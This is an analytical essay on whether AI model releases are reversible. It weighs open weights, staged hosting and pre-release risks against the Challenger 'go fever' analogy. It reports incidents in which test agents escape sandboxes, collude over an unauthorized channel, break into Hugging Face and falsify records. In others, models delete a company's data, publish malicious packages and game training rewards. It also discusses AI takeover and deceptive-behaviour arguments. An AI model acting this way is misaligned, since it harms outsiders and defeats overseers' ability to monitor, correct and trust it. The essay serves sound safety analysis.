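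In tamper-resistant training, the developer leaves the data unchanged but trains the model to resist later attempts to teach it harmful tasks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that tests can easily make these methods look more durable than they are. A method may resist the attack its inventors tried but fail against a slightly different one. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that making future releases safe would still require researchers to develop, among other things, ways to stop users from retraining a model for particular tasks.

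These protections could make misuse harder, and for some models that may be enough. But none of them lets the developer correct a mistake after publication, and a protection that fails will fail for every copy.

### The case for looking only at added risk

Defenders of open weights can accept all of this and still reject the comparison with a launch. They say a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to the risk from models and other tools that people already have. Challenger's crew faced no danger from the boosters until NASA lit them, but if an attacker can already get equivalent help elsewhere, it matters little that nobody can recall the new model.

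OpenAI gave more weight to how much risk the release would add for gpt-oss than for its earlier models, because it would have so few ways to intervene afterwards. This makes some sense, even though one might expect an irreversible release to call for a stricter standard. A developer that can't control what happens after publication can at least ask beforehand whether publication would change anything.

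The gap between open and closed models is also short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Zhang cites an older estimate of six months to a year.

Comparing the release of model weights to a rocket launch leaves out the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues note that researchers need a model's parameters for some work on how models function and how to make them safe, and that independent auditors can check a developer's claims. Organizations can run an open model on their own computers when their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. Defenders against cyberattacks can adapt open models to their own systems without depending on a few companies for access. If a developer withholds the weights, everyone loses these benefits, including people who would never have misused the model.

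Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is uncertain. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must guard against all of them, and that defenders may not trust unreliable AI tools on their most important systems. He cites early expert polling that leans toward an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. The advantage could change over time, since a defender who uses a model to fix a flaw removes it for good, provided users install the fix.

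Hardware costs also limit who can run published models. Stable Diffusion ran on consumer graphics cards with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, but the largest language models need several specialized processors. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of open frontier models is therefore mainly a concern with well-resourced attackers. This is more reassuring about casual misuse than about criminal groups or states, which have money and expertise. Other companies can lower the barrier by running the model for customers, as OctoAI did almost immediately with WizardLM-2.

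### Who takes the irreversible step?

A four-month lag seems like a reason to worry less about any single publication. Suppose a developer knows that someone else will publish an equally capable model in four months. Publishing now would give attackers that capability four months earlier than they would otherwise get it. The decision would still be irreversible, but most of its consequences would happen anyway.

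That reasoning depends on what the lag measures, which in Epoch's figure is the gap between open and closed models. A capability that people can use only through a monitored service is less freely available than one they can download. An open model as skilled as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview would have given attackers without access to Mythos Preview a new capability, even though that capability was months old. If the four-month lag holds for cybersecurity, a restriction like Anthropic's gives defenders about four months to repair their software before attackers can use a comparable tool unobserved.

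So the short lag mostly changes who takes the irreversible step. The developer that first publishes a given capability makes it permanently available. Later publishers add much less, and each can truthfully say so. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider total risk as well as added risk, because a series of small steps could take open models to the High or Critical level without any single release adding much. On the rough scale of the SecureBio results, four releases that each score four points above the last would together raise the best open score by 16 points.

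Comparing each release with the previous one can make every new risk look acceptable while nobody decides whether the total risk is, as happened with the space shuttle's O-rings. But NASA could still have called off the Challenger launch, whereas if one developer withholds its weights, a competitor may publish its own.

Having several developers also limits what any one of them can achieve with a pre-set rule. NASA's decision settled whether Challenger flew, but one developer's decision not to publish doesn't stop the others. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 percent. Better rules at four companies would help, but the outcome would still depend on the fifth. A rule that all five shared would do much more than the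 same rule at one company, and it would also address the complaint that a company that holds back only loses the market to a rival.

The argument from added risk is therefore sound for a model clearly behind what people can already download, but much weaker for one that leads other open models in a dangerous skill. For models between these two cases, the argument's strength depends largely on the baseline used for comparison, and Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on one.

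### Hosting first, then publishing

Developers can combine the two kinds of release by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. The French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on the 27th. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that Mistral would monitor the preview and automatically block malicious requests, while selected cybersecurity organizations and state authorities tested the model through a private API. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, these testers were to receive a version with fewer safety restrictions.

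Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days after the planned date. In CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access." This makes publication resemble a launch, but it is also part of what Mistral offers its customers. Stock regards it partly as an advantage because nobody can cut users off, and after the US government's order on foreign access to Fable 5, customers outside the United States had reason to agree with him.

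The model is hard to run at home. It has about a trillion parameters, and all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A company that wants to offer it as a service needs a separate license from Mistral, but that requirement doesn't stop anyone willing to ignore it.

The evidence on whether Mistral's Large 4 adds risk is mixed. In Mistral's own documentation, open Chinese models score higher on a general capability index, which suggests that Large 4 adds little overall. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, claimed that it was better than the Chinese models in some areas, including cybersecurity. If he is right, people can now download a more capable model for cybersecurity than they could before, and Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier.

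Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate measured for an open model. That figure describes the model as published, so it has the weakness OpenAI's researchers identified a year earlier. The public preview could reveal ordinary faults and how people wanted to use the model, but Mistral filtered requests during the preview, and those filters don't apply to downloaded copies. The private tests were more relevant because the testers had a less restricted version. To estimate the worst case, Mistral would also need to know what the model could do after an attacker retrained it.

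Mistral scheduled 23 days between the preview and publication, ten more than OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted. But OpenAI could still restrict its model when the preview ended. Mistral also announced its publication date before the outside tests had finished, creating the kind of deadline that produces go fever. A condition for publication, such as a maximum level of performance after hostile retraining, would have made the date depend on the results. There is no evidence that the tests gave Mistral a reason to wait, and it may have been prepared to postpone if they had.

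The published model also differed slightly from the one people had tried in the preview. Large 4 was still in training on 6 October, and CNA reports that the released version was an upgrade that drew on testing with governments and companies. Developers are supposed to learn from limited use in this way, but some of the evidence therefore came from an earlier and probably weaker model. If an upgrade to a hosted model causes trouble, the developer can return users to the previous version, whereas Mistral can only publish another version and hope that people switch to it.

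## The view that the decisive step comes before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares work on powerful models to research on dangerous pathogens, which needs strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. It rejects the comparison with cars, which makers crash-test before selling because most of the danger falls on the people who will drive them. A car still in the factory threatens hardly anyone. People debating hosting and open weights make a similar assumption about models, that they become dangerous to the public when the public gets access to them.

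METR describes three dangers that exist before release. Outsiders may steal the model's weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Testing just before release does little about any of them. METR still thinks developers probably need such tests, because they can prevent many harms by outside users, but it objects to treating an unreleased model as safe. If METR is right, the argument from go fever applies first to decisions the public never sees, such as whether to keep training a model.

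### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the same freedom to use them as someone who downloads an open model, though fewer people have the weights unless the thief publishes them.

In a footnote, METR calls training a model "much less reversible" than deploying it or using it internally. A developer can end the misuse of a hosted model by closing access, but if it stops training, the weights it has already produced can still be stolen. Deleting the weights would prevent this if nobody had copied them yet, but a company that has just paid for an expensive training run has a strong incentive to keep them.

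The theft of a model's weights is an awkward fit for the launch comparison. It is irreversible, but the developer doesn't choose when it happens and may never learn of it. The developer does decide whether to train a model that will attract attackers its security can't stop. METR recommends that developers secure their weights before they build more powerful models, and developers could set that condition in advance.

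Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, though its model, Mythos, already existed by then. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

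### A model's first users

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Their organization, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, adds in *All Governances Papers* that some may never be released. A company can use such a system to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest staff, and so build the next system faster than its rivals.

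Internal use before release is a plausible source of go fever. A public release usually comes with an announcement and a published account of the model's risks, so outsiders can object. Internal use can expand without either, and Apollo Research points out that it is sheltered from outside oversight. It also doesn't need anything like the launch team's "go." Staff keep using a model until someone stops them, so the person who wants to stop has to make the case, as Thiokol's engineers did. But a company has no launch date to miss at this stage, so pausing may be easier.

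METR has begun to study what a model could get away with before release. Wiblin reports in *Landmark new METR report* that a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining being a malicious Claude and working out how to get an unauthorized AI system running there. The events of July 2026 were a less hypothetical test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. The agents ran in sandboxes, computer environments that OpenAI believed were isolated from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them.

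Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways out of their sandboxes and began to help one another cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages over a channel OpenAI had not authorized, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

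An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so a rule about public release would not have applied to it. OpenAI had opened the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in. The attack shows that a company can clear a model for the public shortly before that model causes serious trouble in one of the company's own tests. It doesn't show that releasing Sol was a mistake, because customers received Sol with safeguards that the test version lacked.

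OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' behavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team observed such messages as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

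The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message channel or understand what it meant. Their position resembled that of Challenger's launch director, who never heard of the engineers' objections. It is less clear that go fever played a part. The staff on call in June may have felt pressure to keep the test running, or they may have trusted the sandbox and thought the alert was minor.

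Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and concerned OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected that alert to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

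Shutting down the research model took longer than might be expected, given that OpenAI controlled all the computers. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that everything using that family of models was off, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped work on models derived from the one responsible. The two companies could replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers, but they could not undo the disclosure of private data. One agent had copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

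The independent evidence has limits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these agents were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records evaluated. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its response to the incident was outside the investigators' scope, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own.

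### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of its models broke into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic regularly runs such tests before releasing a model. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environment for these. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did.

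In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted some of the company's records, which stopping the test would not restore. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems installed and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. The registry's own defenses removed the package, but this didn't help the systems that had already run it.

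The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two organizations it initially reached had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had caused it in January, about seven months earlier. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

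Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and it thought the models had mistaken a real environment for a simulation. But when its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

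The newer models' results are some evidence that developers can learn from failures inside the company as well as after release, although a model may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet. But Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this serious, so a rule that made release depend on those audits would not have caught it. The tests that did reveal the misbehavior harmed outsiders.

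### How far were the failures contained?

Someone who thinks public release is still the decisive step can accept all of this. The damage was limited, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their tests. If either company had published the weights of the same models, it could not have stopped people from running them.

The companies also proved willing to pause work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's announcement on 18 August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also kept much of the work on its next model, Astra, paused until it could meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased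 models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training.

A developer can sometimes reverse training itself. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards by gaming the way its work was judged. It discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier saved version and changed the environments that had encouraged the behavior. Anthropic caught the error before it had consequences and undid it almost completely.

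These examples suggest that developers can stop despite competition. The summer pauses limited future harm, but they came too late for Hugging Face and the other victims. Calling Anthropic's incidents "contained" is also too generous, because nobody at the company noticed them while they were happening. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

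Public access still matters a lot for misuse, because each new user might misuse the model. This is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and METR doesn't dispute it. For harm that a model does without anyone directing it, the number of users matters less than how often the model runs, what it can reach and which safeguards are on. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack involved tens of thousands of agents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found attacks on real organizations in six of them, or about one in 23,500. Tests before release can therefore produce quite rare failures, but developers learn from them only if someone reads the records.

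Each run can also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Developers switch off safeguards to test what a model can do, and these tests instruct the model to attack something. In a similar test by OpenAI, giving its models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

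That supports the case for containment, since it suggests that developers already have much of what they need but failed to apply it early enough. The monitoring estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the attack. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that one of its new kinds of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

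The incidents are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but weaker evidence that training or internal use includes a step comparable to lighting the boosters. In each case the developer could still stop the model, and the lasting losses were small compared with the loss of Challenger. For the comparison to hold, a model would have to do something much more serious before anyone noticed, or someone would have to steal it. The first possibility is hard to dismiss because detection took eight days in one case and seven months in another.

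### What a release rule leaves open

A rule that only forbids releasing a dangerous model lets a developer keep training it, connect it to more tools and give more employees access. The pressure that distorts judgment about a release can also distort these decisions.

The clearest example is training, where a decision to continue can pass a fault on to whatever the company tests or uses next. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and that reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed ones as false alarms. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. At OpenAI, the model that led the July attack had trained during the weeks when agents could reach the unauthorized message channel. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorized communication became more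 common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

The choice of tools also mattered. OpenAI let its agents use an internal service for installing software because some tasks needed it, and the agents got out through that service. The UK government's AI Security Institute went further and deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Both decisions were made for ordinary practical reasons, and a committee deciding on a release would not have reviewed either of them.

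Safety frameworks already cover some decisions made before release. METR's comparison of developers' policies lists conditions for halting development separately from conditions for halting deployment. But these conditions apply when a named dangerous capability appears before the developer has protections ready. When OpenAI decided to resume testing on 7 July, the question was instead whether staff understood a recent failure well enough to continue. METR's proposal that developers test for dangerous capabilities before a model goes into widespread internal use would not have settled that question either.

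After the attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that comes closer. Responders should pause the activity after an alert of the most severe kind unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the opposite of what Lund described. The rule might have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but only if someone had classed that day's alert as severe.

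## The view that a sufficiently capable AI allows only one attempt

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause, investigate and repair during the incidents of 2026 because none of the models involved was capable enough to stop them. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that to change. His essay is about aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Aligning an AI means giving it goals its developers would want it to have. He argues that humanity gets one attempt at aligning an ASI, because a badly aligned one could kill everyone and leave nobody to try again.

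On this view, the moment that resembles a launch is when an AI that could defeat humanity if it tried is first run, no matter who has access to it. The public release and the publication of weights are not that moment.

### A lander, a probe and a line of forts

Yudkowsky uses the failures of Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line to answer people who think they have escaped the problem of having only one attempt. He uses each failure to address a different reason for their confidence.

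Engineers were confident about Viking 1 because they could repair the lander's software by radio. Their battery update cut the radio link, which left them unable to correct the error. They tried to work out where the antenna might now be pointing, but never regained contact. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to an airplane's wings, which keep the airplane up without making it weightless. By the same reasoning, the ability to pause or roll back a model helps a developer only while nothing has disabled it.

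Viking's means of correction worked for years, so the case is not a reason to leave one out. Leaving the battery alone was also dangerous. A reply under the essay points out that a completely flat battery would have permanently disabled the lander. A rule against risky updates might therefore have replaced one permanent loss with another, though a rule requiring a full test on a copy of the lander might have caught the fault.

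Yudkowsky uses the example of Mars Observer to answer people who rely on experience. He accepts that NASA had learned a great deal from earlier missions, and that this knowledge got the $813 million probe almost to Mars. But he argues that NASA had not learned enough for this mission, which differed from all the others.

France had also learned from experience. Its planners expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to move troops to meet it. The Germans got through faster than that, and France had no chance to try again.

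One commenter disputes this history, drawing on military historians. On their account, France built the Maginot Line to push the German attack into Belgium, where the French army would meet it in a single decisive battle. The forts diverted the attack as planned, but the army lost the battle. This account attributes the mistake to the army instead of the forts, but France still had only one attempt. Another commenter raises a stronger objection to the analogy by pointing out that Germany also had only one attempt, and won. Failure in a single attempt is permanent but not necessarily likely.

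### From survivable failures to one attempt

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Below some level of capability, an AI that turns against people cannot defeat them, so they survive its failures and can learn from them.
2. Above that level, a failure may kill everyone or leave nobody able to correct it.
3. Developers can therefore experiment safely only below that level.
4. Whatever they learn there has to hold above it, the first time they rely on it.

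The difficulty lies in step 4, because conditions change once the AI is capable enough to win a fight with humanity. A weaker AI that reasons well will realize that it would lose, so it has a reason to behave whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky compares testing the weaker AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A dishonest person may repay the ten dollars and wait for the billion. Yudkowsky also thinks the change in conditions will be much larger than the one between NASA's test chambers and space, because AI developers understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood space.

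According to Yudkowsky, developers commit a fallacy of composition if they reply that they'll take many small steps and correct each mistake along the way, because they assume that the whole has the properties of its parts. The founder of a shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but usually gets one chance at the company before the money runs out. Yudkowsky also imagines a French official who rejects talk of a single attempt because German battalions will cross the border one after another, giving France time to learn. The battalions did arrive one after another, but France could not rebuild its defenses between them.

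This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from continuity alone, as OpenAI sometimes seems to when it describes a "continuous" world. But it shows only that a project made of recoverable steps may still be irrecoverable as a whole, which is less than Yudkowsky wants to establish. Whether AI development is such a project depends on whether there is a level of capability above which failure is permanent, and on how poorly lessons learned below that level apply above it.

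Another commenter asks whether the label "one-shot" adds anything, since extinction is irreversible whatever causes it. A comparison with an asteroid suggests that it does. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, people can send another if there is still time, whereas a failed attempt to align an ASI would itself prevent the next attempt. A launch is one-shot in the same sense, because failure destroys what is needed to try again.

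### How much can developers learn beforehand?

Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing of getting alignment right on the "first critical try." In a reply the same year, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that there would be such a try. He objected that Yudkowsky often moved from this claim to the separate claim that developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thought they could learn a lot, for example by building small models of alignment failures and studying how an AI might behave well to deceive its developers.

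Yudkowsky denies holding the second claim, and the 2022 text supports him, since it says people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The 2026 essay makes the distinction clearer by focusing on whether developers will learn enough. But neither man gives a way to measure what "enough" would be, so their disagreement about how dangerous AI is remains largely unresolved.

Christiano gives reasons to expect more of the lessons from weak systems to carry over to strong ones. He sees no need for a sudden jump between the two, because developers can keep training and checking an AI as its abilities gradually grow. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before becoming catastrophically dangerous. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how hard it would be to stop at a system that can do research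 by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

Christiano does worry about the companies, however. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but he thinks developers can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would compel them to solve it until it was too late. He concludes that having only one critical attempt makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. This resembles the worry about go fever, which also concerns what organizations do with knowledge they already have.

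Sam Marks complained in 2022 that the idea of a first critical try downplayed trial and error on non-critical tries. In a comment under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, he restates his view in terms of probability, arguing that each level of AI capability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe and that developers can substantially change that chance by preparing with weaker systems. They can use those systems to study alignment, strengthen the world's defenses or do safety research. How much this helps depends on how much time they have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

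A made-up example shows how much that resemblance matters. Suppose ten successive generations of AI each carry an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 40 percent. If preparation halves the risk in each generation, the total falls to about 22 percent, but if it reduces the risk by only a tenth, the total is still about 37 percent. Marks expects the dangerous generations to end eventually, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the problem from then on. If they never ended, even a steadily falling risk might not be enough. For example, if the chances were one in two, then one in three, one in four and so on, catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

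Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having only one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People also get some difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by first working in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. He thinks the real concern about AI is that developers may not be able to do this.

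The moon landing supports both sides. NASA landed on the first attempt, but two years earlier the Apollo 1 fire had killed three astronauts during a test on the ground. NASA changed the spacecraft and continued the program. Yudkowsky could agree that such projects succeed by learning from earlier failures and still say that an ASI offers no equivalent of the ground test.

### What makes an attempt a first attempt

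Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which runs exercises about the future of AI, agrees with Yudkowsky but treats being first as a matter of degree. In a comment under the essay, he contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit with an eleventh trip to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that returned safely. The eleventh trip has a new crew, but that difference shouldn't matter. Developers therefore need to ask whether an AI at the critical moment will differ in a way that matters from everything they have tested.

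Kokotajlo expects several such differences. Developers often change many things at once between models. An AI running a whole research program would also encounter ideas and arguments that were absent from testing, and might change its goals as a result. Worst of all, it might be able to tell a test from real use. In his analogy, NASA could learn very little from testing a space capsule whose software contains a variable recording whether the flight is a test, with effects on the rest of the program that nobody can inspect.

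Another commenter, drawing on research into forecasting, replies that almost nothing is unique. People can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who claims that one future step will differ crucially from all earlier ones needs an argument for it. This seems reasonable as a starting point, but it doesn't show that gradual testing is informative. A further comment gives the counterexample of a nuclear bomb that someone fears might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, won't show whether the full-sized bomb would do so. Smaller steps make a larger one safer only if they would reveal the fault that makes the larger one dangerous.

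That test is more useful than arguing about whether progress is smooth. OpenAI's long-running model showed a habit of getting around restrictions while its mistakes were still small, so the company could study the fault and train against it. An AI that behaved well only because it expected to lose would give no comparable warning. Cases like OpenAI's show that developers can learn from weaker systems, but they are little evidence of how well developers would handle a fault that gave no such warning.

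### Could people avoid the critical attempt?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that AI will at some point be able to take over. Carlsmith asks whether people could prevent this even if they build very capable systems. He defines a decisive strategic advantage roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries, and divides it into four cases.

In the simplest case, a single AI could take over without help. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI from ever being able to do this, by keeping power widely distributed and defensive technology strong. But that may require relying on other powerful AIs, for instance to defend computer networks, and those AIs might be able to take over if they coordinated. Preventing them from communicating unmonitored could help, though he doubts it would work against highly superintelligent systems.

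The two remaining cases don't require the AIs to coordinate. Many AIs might seize power separately within a short time, perhaps because a war or natural disaster gave them all an opportunity. Or they might do it over a longer period, which Carlsmith considers easier to prevent because people would have more time to notice and correct each attempt.

Yudkowsky anticipates the proposal that several ASIs could restrain one another. He writes that if the whole arrangement fails, everyone is dead and there is still no second attempt. He also expects ASIs to negotiate well enough to reach a bargain that excludes humans. The first point is correct but doesn't answer Carlsmith, who grants that such an arrangement could fail. Its value is that one AI's failure would no longer be enough to kill everyone. People may have some control over how much depends on any one AI, whereas NASA had no comparable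 way to make a shuttle crew survive the loss of its boosters.

An AI that wants to take over may also have to succeed the first time, since a failed attempt would alert people. Carlsmith lists catching such attempts as one way developers could learn. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagree about how reassuring this is. An AI could try again if nobody noticed the first attempt or if it had already copied itself elsewhere, and companies might treat early failures as ordinary security problems.

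### A race between drift and correction

One commenter proposes dropping the phrase "one-shot" and describing the problem in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course. A controller detects when a system drifts and corrects it. Control fails when the system drifts faster than the controller can correct it.

In a simple version, an error grows by *d* each day and nobody notices for *T* days, so it reaches *d* × *T* before anyone responds. People can recover if that amount is below the point of no return and they then correct the error faster than it grows.

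Each of the three historical failures involved a different part of this description. Viking 1 lost its only channel for correction, so the rate of correction fell to zero. On Mars Observer, no sensor detected the vapor building up, so nobody knew there was anything to correct. France underestimated how fast the Germans would advance and overestimated how fast it could respond.

An advanced AI could make each of these quantities worse by acting faster than people, hiding what it was doing and interfering with attempts to correct it. The commenter acknowledges that classical control theory assumes faults are not deliberate, so it doesn't cover a system that works against its controllers.

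This restatement makes the disagreement easier to examine because some of the quantities are measurable. Detection took OpenAI eight days in July, and took Anthropic about seven months in one case. Delays like these are tolerable if a model can do little lasting damage in that time, but much less so if the next model works ten times faster. The restatement also shows why a record of successful corrections is limited evidence, since those corrections involved systems slower and weaker than the ones people are worried about.

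### A rule for a threshold nobody can see

If Yudkowsky is right, nobody could correct a mistaken release of a sufficiently capable AI, and the mistake would be as grave as possible. The argument for precommitment would then have the premise that staged release seemed to remove. By waiting mistakenly, people would still lose only the benefits of having the system sooner, though for some those benefits would be large.

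If there is only one attempt, go fever is at its most dangerous, and Kokotajlo expects a lot of it. He thinks a company close to building superintelligence might pause for a month to test its systems but certainly not for a year, because its competitors would overtake it. In several of his organization's exercises, participants playing the AIs warned that they could not reliably align the next generation, and participants playing chief executives overruled them. This is weak evidence about real executives, who would have more to lose, but it shows how easily people find a reason to continue. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if companies race as they now plan to, though he says he has no good quantitative way to estimate it.

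However, a pre-set rule against crossing a threshold is useful only if people can recognize the threshold beforehand. NASA knew to the second when Challenger's boosters would light. Christiano warns that there may be no "fire alarm" before catastrophically risky AI exists, and Carlsmith writes that people won't necessarily know when the first critical attempt is taking place. There may also be no single threshold, only a succession of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried to take over.

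A capable AI might also hide its abilities during testing. Christiano thinks this is less likely than Yudkowsky does, because training rewards impressive performance and so selects against systems that hold back. Even if Christiano is right, testing an AI's abilities doesn't show how it would choose to act once it could overpower humans.

Developers could instead stop well short of wherever they think the danger begins. But the right margin depends on how much of what they learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about. Because of that uncertainty, a cautious limit would look arbitrary under pressure to anyone who wanted to proceed, much as 53°F did to Marshall's managers when Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. The uncertainty is also a reason to set the limit early, since developers are unlikely to choose a better one with a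 competitor close behind.

Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed at unforgiving projects largely because they refuse the ones they don't understand well enough. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops aging would decline, however careful NASA's methods are, because science has no adequate theory of how such a virus would work. He thinks people understand aging much better than what happens inside a language model, so nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. But in *AGI Ruin* he wrote that people might well solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries.

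His conclusion amounts to a rule against making the attempt, set in advance rather than after a test result. Under this rule, no one has to recognize the last safe moment, but someone still has to define what counts as an attempt, and a company that improves its models gradually may never take a step it would call one. One commenter on his essay suggests a worldwide pause at roughly human-level AI, where mistakes might be serious enough to learn from without being fatal. The commenter admits that this would require every major developer to be willing to stop, and someone to judge correctly that mistakes at that level would be survivable.

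## Whether access to a released model can be withdrawn in practice

A developer could not withdraw an AI capable enough to resist shutdown, but withdrawing the models companies sell today poses more ordinary problems. Someone has to notice a model's fault in time, and the developer has to be able and willing to cut off access. Even then, some harm may remain, and competitors may have copied some of the model's abilities. The case for staged release depends on handling each of these problems fairly well, and success with one is little evidence about the others.

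### Fable 5 goes offline

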